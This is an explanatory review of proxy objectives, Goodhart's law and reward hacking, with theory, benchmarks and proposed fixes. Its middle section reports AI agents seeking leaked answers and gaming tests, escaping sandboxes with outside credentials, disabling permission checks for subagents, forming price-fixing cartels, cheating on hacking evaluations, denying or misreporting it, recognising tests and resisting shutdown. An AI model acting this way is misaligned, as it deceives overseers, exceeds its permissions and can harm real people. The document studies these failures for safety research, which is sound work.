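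The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in their later paper: people want oxygen because they evolved on Earth, where it is available. Attainable outcomes may therefore be better on average than conceivable ones.

The factor of a billion also depends on the designer fixing the objective before the agent finds out what is attainable. In the simplified case, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need only 2.33 bits. The agent could also show the designer attainable outcomes one at a time, and would find a safe one after about a hundred on average. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should keep learning about preferences while they work. This works only if the designer can recognise a safe history, which is doubtful when nobody has thought of the danger.

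Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which weakens the conclusion in two ways. First, at roughly one bit per letter, a trillion words of English contain about five trillion bits, or two thousand times the bound in the example, so they would meet the bound even if only one bit in a thousand concerned what people want. Second, human writing also describes how the world works. The theorem assumes that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the true reward, but an objective learned from writing about power grids could concentrate on things that power grids can do.

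Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement is far higher than in the example. They suggest it might take terabytes to specify one outcome, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. That estimate is right only if safe histories are inconceivably rare, because the formula depends on how rare they are and not on how long their description is. A more serious problem is that a system can have information about human preferences without using it in its objective. For example, a company could take a model that perfectly predicts how people would feel about a blackout and train it to minimise running costs.

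The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises its proxy. Developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly maximising anything, and they prove that a suitable proxy can do good if optimisation is limited. The theorem therefore describes a limiting case and doesn't show how close current systems are to it.

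### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that assign the correct value to almost every state. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation pressure grows without limit, whatever optimisation method the agent uses. This definition sets a higher bar for catastrophe than the one used by Marklund and colleagues, who reject the worst case as the standard.

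In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach.

| Setting | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is correct for three out of four settings, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever the training process allows at least one wrong value. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy guaranteed to be correct for 99.9999% of them could still be catastrophic.

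The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect, because a proxy is then catastrophic only if it is wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. Values in this model cannot exceed 1, so if letting both trains go straight were worth 1, a wrong value for the crash alone could at most tie with it. The agent could still cause a crash if it happened to break the tie the wrong way.

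In worlds that vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy always exists, even if training tolerates only rare, small errors. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. Tests on random states are very unlikely to hit the spike, but an agent that maximises the proxy will end up there.

Like the result on badly weighted features, these theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training will find one. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural, and that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training produces. Training seems to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

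Suppose exactly one of the four railway values, picked at random, is wrong and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses the best setting 75% of the time and crashes the trains 2.5% of the time. Random errors become more dangerous as the number of options grows. If 1% of the values are wrong in a system with twenty switches, about ten thousand settings have wrong values, and about a thousand of those values are above 0.9. If no setting is truly worth more than 0.9, the highest proxy value is almost certainly an error, and the setting it belongs to is on average no better than a random one.

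### When high scores are mostly errors

More generally, the result of selecting for a high proxy depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. A quantity *X* has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every *t* > 0, *e*<sup>*tx*</sup>*P*(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity as *x* grows. Financial returns are a standard example. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large on its own.

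Suppose that half of all plans are good, and that an agent scores a good plan as 1 plus an error and a bad plan as 0 plus an error. The table gives the probability that a plan is good, given its score, for four kinds of error.

| Score | Light tail (normal) | Borderline (Laplace) | Heavy tail (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | Normal, but twice as spread out for bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
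| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

A score of 5 requires an error of 4 if the plan is good and 5 if it is bad. If errors are normal, the larger error is 90 times less likely, so a score of 5 is strong evidence that the plan is good. If errors have the heavy tail, the larger error is about half as likely as the smaller one, so the evidence is much weaker. With the same heavy tail, a score of 100 is almost no evidence either way, because errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely.

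*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these patterns for an agent that draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, when true reward is bounded. As *N* grows, expected true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the average of a random draw with heavy-tailed errors. The paper also proves that if errors are most variable for bad answers, the selected answer can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normal, as the last column illustrates.

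Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved similar results for true utility with no upper limit. They consider a proxy that is the sum of true utility and an independent error, and look only at options whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. As the threshold rises, expected true utility grows without bound if the error has a sufficiently light tail. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, expected true utility falls back to the average over all options. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart" and show that a KL penalty does not rule it out.

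How bad that average is depends on where the options come from. If they are plans that human operators might propose, the average is probably close to baseline value, and the result is a disappointment. If they include every setting the equipment allows, the average may be close to orthogonal value.

The method of selection matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that drawing *n* samples and keeping the one with the highest reward avoids the severe form of this problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The highest reward among *n* samples grows only as a power of log *n*, whereas a trained policy can shift probability toward a few enormous errors.

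Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish three regimes of Goodhart's law by comparing the tails of the true goal and the proxy's error. The law is benign when the true goal has the heavier tail, because optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless (weak) and then harmful (strong). They argue that nobody can know in advance which regime applies, because measuring the error would require a formal statement of the true goal. They also consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the proxy leaves so many dimensions of behaviour unconstrained. They seem right that the regime can't be known in advance, but this gives little support to treating the strong regime as the default, because nobody can know that the error's tail is heavy without measuring it.

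Tail thickness alone doesn't determine whether the result is a catastrophe. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true goal is low. As the proxy threshold *m* rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where a larger *b* means a lighter tail. A lighter tail therefore does more harm in this case. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the expected goal by 100 if *b* is 3 and by 1,000 if *b* is 4.

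Kwa and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which the highest proxy scores go mostly to mediocre options. Suppose true utility is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it exactly except when true utility is between −1 and 1, where the proxy's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 2. Expected true utility then stays below 1, however strictly the agent selects for a high proxy score.

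The evidence on real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, which score answers during training. The scores for thousands of sampled texts looked mostly light-tailed, and an automated search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimising against reward models can eventually lower true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the errors are not independent of quality.

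More recently, Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures among the highest-scoring answers were rare, and all occurred in code generation. But they also proved that the result of a search among *N* answers depends mostly on the top 1/*N* of the ranking, so a small test cannot rule out failures in a larger search. For example, if a flaw affects the top millionth of answers, a set of 32 has about a 0.003% chance of including an affected answer, while a set of a million has a 63% chance.

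## What do current AI systems do when their objective leaves something out?

Real coding agents already cheat much like the one in Marklund and colleagues' story about the electricity company, but on a smaller scale. Developers train them largely on *verifiable rewards*. An agent gets a software project and a description of a fault, and earns the reward if its code passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for the goal of repairing the fault correctly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns the reward without doing the intended task.

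### Coding agents that look for the answer

Yuntao Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine coding models 20 hard tasks from three open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM), with three attempts at each. The public versions of these projects already contain the fixes, so Gui blocked the internet and removed all later history from the agents' copies. Nearly every model looked for the finished fix anyway. They searched the project's history for later changes, then the version-control system's raw storage for deleted ones, and finally the whole disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that its builders might have left the fix behind. It tried all three kinds of search and the blocked network before falling back on its own plan.

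Gui lists what each model did on each task but gives no overall rates. The two MiniMax models looked for the answer on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so only on a task about build settings, where inspecting installed packages was part of the job. No model looked for the answer on two of the easier tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address. Gui also cites earlier audits in which cutting off the internet did not stop such searches, but naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced them.

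Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. That would explain why they keep searching where there is nothing to find, but the experiment did not test this by varying the training. The behaviour may not always be a failure, since someone who only wants a bug fixed might be glad to receive the official fix. But it defeats the purpose when the developer wants to measure or train the ability to repair code, and on an ordinary computer the same search could reach private files and passwords.

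*SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether the software works. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while held-out tests combine the features as a real user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap between their pass rates on the visible and held-out tests grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking. That is probably too strong, because an agent can make an honest mistake when it combines features, but a user who trusted the visible tests ends up with broken software in either case.

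The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks that require tools. The share of runs in which the agent used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks, so an agent could do well without cheating.

Models cheat more often when a task can't be solved honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no legitimate solution, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. Anthropic's earlier models all cheated more often in both cases.

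### Finding another way instead of asking

An agent should report when a task is impossible, and it could ask what the user meant when an instruction is incomplete. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a user who asked an early version of Mythos Preview to rewrite some code, which required deleting files, but forgot to give the model the deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, when a single question to the user would have resolved the problem.

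According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's list of faults in Mythos Preview includes silently reinterpreting problems and making assumptions without telling the user. These are types of behaviour and individual cases, so they don't show how often models ask for clarification when they should.

### Unauthorised steps

For its November 2026 models, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

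Such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that, in monitored internal use, the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. It also occasionally started subordinate agents with permission checks turned off. These acts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and not some independent goal. That could still mean up to 10,000 cases in every hundred million completions, and the rate includes only cases the monitoring caught.

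An objective can also leave out the law. Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated businesses. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally prone models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' own account, describes the model calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursuing it as "market stabilization". The model often justified its conduct by saying that nobody real would be hurt.

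In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its hacking tests. In each test, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, under rules about what it may attack. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each and that all five tried to cheat. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. An automated monitor flagged these attempts and may have missed some. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

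One of the tests was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Agents in another AISI test did reach people outside it. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, and it was able to resume most of those it had paused. AISI describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

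### How a proxy fails as pressure rises

These studies count exploits in finished models. They don't show how true utility changes as optimisation pressure increases, but an older experiment did. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by keeping the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. They varied the size of the proxy, the amount of its training data and the size of the language model.

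The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here *α* and *β* are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted separately for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). For example, if *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the curve would peak at *d* = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. The gain would return to zero at *d* = 5. Larger proxies and more data allowed higher gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores did not start to fall any sooner.

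Later theoretical work suggested that the divergence is a less reliable warning than it had seemed. Kwa and colleagues explain that a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because extreme scores are common enough under the original policy that making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty. They conclude that staying close to the original model can't be the only reason training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

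Training has also changed since Gao and colleagues scored single answers with a learned model. Coding agents now take long sequences of actions and earn rewards from tests. Real software has no gold score, and *SpecBench*'s held-out tests only partly substitute for one.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

The evidence doesn't show a consistent relationship between capability and cheating. AISI found no correlation between the two and concluded that the details of training matter a good deal. In *SpecBench*, smaller models had larger gaps. Anthropic's sandbox rates fell steeply from one model to the next, but Fable 5 colluded more often than the older Opus 4.8. Training therefore seems to matter more than capability, at least over the range these studies cover.

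Some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in a coding environment with a tempting shortcut. In half of the comparison, peralice began the prompt by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

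| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line, the new model's cheating rate fell by less than half, although the right-hand column alone would suggest that it had almost stopped cheating. Even that may overstate the improvement if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the test by itself. The line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. The post describes its results as tentative, and they come from a single environment.

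The same post describes a wider benchmark in which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In some of the recorded cases, the model misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first took these cases for grading errors because the model's explanations seemed honest.

Anthropic measures test recognition by examining a model's internal activity during simulated conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

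Recognition alone doesn't seem to explain how those two older models behaved. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same recognition scores, but Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The comparison is rough, because the recognition scores come from a different test and a model may recognise a sandbox more easily than a simulated conversation. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem, but in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

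### Small failures and catastrophes

Ordinary proxy failure is well established. Gao and colleagues measured the true objective with a "gold" score and found that it fell as they optimised a proxy harder. Current agents also sometimes sacrifice things their objective leaves out, even when told not to. How often they do this depends on the task, their training and whether they can succeed honestly.

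It is much harder to draw conclusions about catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues, whose theory attributes the danger to extraordinary competence, acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. This is little evidence for or against their theory, because we would expect mostly minor failures if it is wrong, or if it is right and current agents aren't competent enough to cause a catastrophe.

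Tests of this size could also miss rare disasters. If one scenario in a thousand ended in disaster, a run of 1,800 scenarios would have about a 17% chance of containing none. A sandbox also limits the damage an agent can do, so an act that would do serious harm elsewhere may appear in a test as only a minor breach.

A lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean less expected harm. Anthropic's sandbox rate fell by a factor of about 13 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but if developers gave the newer model enough access that each failure did 20 times as much damage, expected harm would still rise. Anthropic made a similar point in April when, as Transformer reports, it called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low"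 to "low", citing the recent incidents in hacking tests.

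## Can the objective be designed to allow for what it omits?

Nobody can list and forbid every harmful trick in advance, so researchers have looked for objectives that make some allowance for what their designers left out.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

One approach is for the agent to treat its stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may therefore drive into it.

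Inverse reward design works as follows:

1. The robot describes each route by a list of features *φ*, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights *w*\*.
2. Alice chose her own weights *w̃* with a particular training environment *M̃* in mind. The robot assumes that she chose fairly well for that environment:

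$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here *φ̃* is the average of the features over the routes that Alice's weights produce in training, and *β* is how good a designer the robot assumes she is.

3. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each candidate set of true weights.
4. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry in *φ̃* is zero. Two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava explain Alice's choice equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were. It has learned that she dislikes grass, but nothing about lava.
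5. The robot draws a sample of candidates and picks the route that does best under whichever candidate is least favourable to it.

The caution in the last step is essential because a robot that maximised its average reward across the candidates would act exactly as if it were certain of the average weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The cautious robot avoided lava much better than a literal one. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains labelled each square first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as the target, and the cautious robot did worse because working from the labels made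 it harder to infer what Alice might really want.

The cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would also stay away from a giant pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward to be at least roughly among the candidates, and its model of Alice's mistakes doesn't allow for systematic bias. The robot's choice depends, too, on what counts as zero reward. If one of two actions is worth zero under every candidate, the robot takes it unless the other is worth more than zero under all of them. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) added queries to the designer, so the robot could eventually learn that gold is good.

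The method still requires designers to say how bad a cascade on the power grid could plausibly be, though not exactly how bad it would be. Suppose the agent knows that a cascade has a 1% probability, but its designers wrote the objective without considering cascades. The agent therefore considers candidate objectives that multiply the cascade column by a weight *k*, from zero up to a maximum set by the designers. The expected utilities are 19.76 + 0.1*k* for small retuning, 34.15 − 2*k* for large retuning and 57.4 − 20*k* for loosened protection. An agent that plans for the worst candidate loosens protection if the maximum is below about 1.3, chooses large retuning if it is between about 1.3 and 7.2, and chooses small retuning if it is higher.

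If the agent's model contains no cascade, every candidate objective gives the same ranking and the agent loosens protection. Inverse reward design addresses errors in the objective, and it worked on the test maps because the robot's sensors could detect the lava.

### Using several proxies at once

A designer could also give the agent several proxies, hoping that a plan that exploits a flaw in one will score badly on the others. For language models, this usually means an *ensemble* of reward models, which developers train separately. They then combine the scores by taking the mean or by using a more cautious rule, such as subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

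Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Much of what a single reward model favours therefore comes from chance differences in training, which averaging can cancel out. Ensembles did better than single models, and those with varied pretraining did best. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for this by proving that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on the original model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. It then derives how quickly averaging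 reward models improves the result.

Averaging reward models cannot remove errors that they all share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, ensembles did not stop language models tuned for factual accuracy from writing summaries that were too short, those tuned for summary quality from writing ones that were too long, or assistants from overusing stock formats.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much error is left. If *J* judges each have error variance *σ*² and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the average error is

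$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the number of judges grows, but the second approaches *ρσ*². If *ρ* is 0.5, four judges are worth only 1.6 independent ones, and adding more judges can never make the group worth more than two. In Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the answer really were that much better, so nobody can detect the error from the scores alone. Detecting it takes an outside measure of quality, and Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in a single outside measure can't be distinguished from an error the judges share. When they compared two held-out judges that could serve as outside measures, the rank correlation between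 them was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it isn't clear what to check the ensemble against when there is no verifiable answer.

Ensembles still help a little. When Afrin and Shihab used reward models to pick one of 32 answers to a maths problem, five models together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models did on average. No more elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. The benefit may not last under sustained training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on maths problems rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising.

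A grid company might combine fuel costs, maintenance costs, short outages and customer complaints. If it measures them only in routine months, loosened protection could score well on all four. A physical test of how the equipment handles an overload would probably be more useful than a fifth proxy of the same kind. Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss features that nobody can measure.

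### Changing the proxy as conditions change

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a fixed proxy does harm because the agent goes on making trades after they have stopped being worthwhile. A designer could prevent this by changing the proxy in time. To decide when, they define the *sensitivity* of feature *i* as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

A feature's sensitivity is roughly how much true utility rises for each extra unit of resources spent on it. In Neth's example with two features, true utility is *x* + *y* and the agent has reached (4, 2) by maximising *x*. At that point *y* is four times as sensitive as *x*, so the designer should switch the proxy to *y*. The agent then gives up some *x* to gain *y*, and true utility rises from 6 to about 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32). The sensitivities are now equal, and the designer should stop the agent before it gives up too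 much *x*.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy covers the most sensitive features and weighs them correctly, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. An agent that may waste resources could destroy much of an ignored feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

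This method can get stuck when the most sensitive features tie. In the content recommendation example, suppose the system produces about 9.4 units of revenue and 2 units of each of the other three features. Those three are equally sensitive, and a proxy that covers two of them might lead the agent to sacrifice the third. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose a second version, in which the proxy covers only the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds everything else constant. In the example, the agent would trade revenue for one of the other features, and repeating this eventually leads to the best feasible state.

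Neth objects that the second version requires the designer to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, although the designer used a proxy because nobody could do this. Holding the other features constant requires measuring them too. This objection is decisive when a feature is impossible to measure, but weaker when measuring it is possible but expensive. A company that can't monitor its safety margins continuously might be able to audit them once a month and adjust the agent's objective.

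A bigger problem for the grid is that the audit relies on the company's own understanding of the dangers. Engineers who had never considered a cascade might judge protection to be the least valuable use of resources. Under the second version, the agent would then trade protection for something else.

Stopping the agent once things are visibly getting worse is less demanding, but it could work only against gradual decline, not rare disasters. If a cascade has a 1% chance of happening each month, loosened protection will look successful for more than eight years on average before the first one.

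### Learning preferences during deployment

Marklund and colleagues describe three ways an agent could keep learning about preferences while it works. The designer can comment on what it does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn what people want from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues do not settle when such learning would prevent a catastrophe.

Research on robots shows how much an agent might learn from a single correction. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a system that learns two separate value functions, one from when a person steps in and the other from comparing the person's correction with what the robot had planned to do.

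This kind of learning works best for mistakes that people notice in ordinary operation. An operator who sees nothing wrong with loosened protection won't step in, and an agent that treats silence as approval will become more confident in its plan. The agent also won't ask about a cascade it has never considered.

### Preferences that leave some options unranked

Most of these methods combine everything people want into one number, so a large enough gain in one of those things can make up for a loss in any other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe agents need a different kind of objective.

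A person has *incomplete preferences* if there are options they cannot rank, even as equally good. Developers usually make annotators choose between two answers anyway. Suppose an annotator compares two grid plans, one of which is 3 points better on cost and 2 points worse on safety. If the annotator weights cost at 40% and safety at 60%, these differences cancel out. If the weights vary slightly from day to day, the annotator will choose each plan about half the time.

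A reward model trained on these choices would treat the two plans as equally good, which is different from being unable to rank them. Any small improvement to one of two equally good plans would make it the better plan, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to after such an improvement. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting annotators say that they can't choose, and giving the agent a separate utility function for each consideration. One option then counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one.

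The drawback is that the agent often has no best option. If the grid agent treats the three worlds as separate considerations, it can rule out leaving the grid alone, because small retuning is better in all three. It can't rank the other three plans, so loosened protection is still permissible. An agent with incomplete preferences can recognize that there is a trade-off, but a person still has to settle it.

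### Ranking constraints above the goal

Benavoli and colleagues also argue for *non-Archimedean* utilities, under which some losses outweigh any amount of gain. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 100 for obeying an instruction to shut down, and each task it would leave unfinished is worth 30. It obeys when it has three tasks left but not when it has four. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the agent would have no reason to prefer one that does better work.

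A *lexicographic* utility avoids both problems. The agent first compares plans on the most important requirement and considers the next one only if the plans tie. Benavoli and colleagues would put obeying shutdown instructions and not killing people at the top.

Developers already intend language models to follow a priority ordering, in which the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the developer) overrides the user's requests. Models don't always follow it, so specifying a priority doesn't ensure that training produces it. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

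An agent that follows its priorities perfectly can still be unable to act when every action carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that strictly obeys "do not kill" might refuse to drive anywhere, because any trip could end in a fatal accident. If the rule forbids every action with any chance of causing a death, and doing nothing also carries some chance, the robot has no permitted option.

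A rule to minimise the risk always permits at least one action, but it makes the agent's other goals almost irrelevant, because real plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. Suppose the grid agent's first priority is to minimise the probability of a regional blackout, and its second is to maximise expected utility. If leaving the grid alone and small retuning both carry no risk of a blackout, the agent chooses small retuning for its higher expected utility. But if small retuning raises the probability of a blackout by one in a billion, the agent leaves the grid alone, giving up almost 20 units of utility to avoid an expected loss of about 0.000002.

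The designer could tell the agent to ignore risks below one in a million. This lets the second priority affect the agent's choices again, but an agent that makes a million independent decisions, each with a risk just below the limit, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one blackout. Limiting the agent's total risk would prevent this, but the designer would have to accept that ordinary gains can justify some risk of catastrophe.

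Obeying a shutdown instruction is an easier case. Benavoli and colleagues note that the instruction is clear and that people can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Obedience is also mostly within the agent's control. Many plans satisfy the requirement equally well, so the agent can still choose the most useful one.

Similarly, a ban on loosening protection works even if the agent's model contains no cascade. Requiring that agent to minimise the probability of a blackout would not work, because it assigns every plan a zero probability of causing one. The ban only covers an action that somebody thought to list, but it need not sacrifice much expected utility. Compared with letting the agent choose loosened protection, the ban lowers expected utility by 5.25 units if the probability of a cascade is 1%, and raises it by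 13 units if the probability is 2%.

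## Does risk aversion protect against risks the agent has not modelled?

A risk-neutral grid agent loosens the protection even when its model includes a 1% chance of a cascade. A designer might therefore want an agent that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and could build one in several ways.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Suppose an agent can either take $40 for certain or toss a coin to win $100 or nothing. The toss is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it.

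An agent with *concave utility* gains less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before. If its utility from *x* dollars is 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/100</sup>, the sure $40 gives it a utility of 0.330 and the toss gives it 0.316 on average, so it takes the $40. This agent still maximises expected utility. Its *certainty equivalent* for the toss, the sure amount it considers equally good, is about $38.

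*CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes. An agent that maximises it ignores everything else. If *q<sub>X</sub>*(*u*) is the value that *X* falls below with probability *u*, then CVaR at level *a* is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(X)=\frac{1}{a}\int_0^a q_X(u)\,du$$

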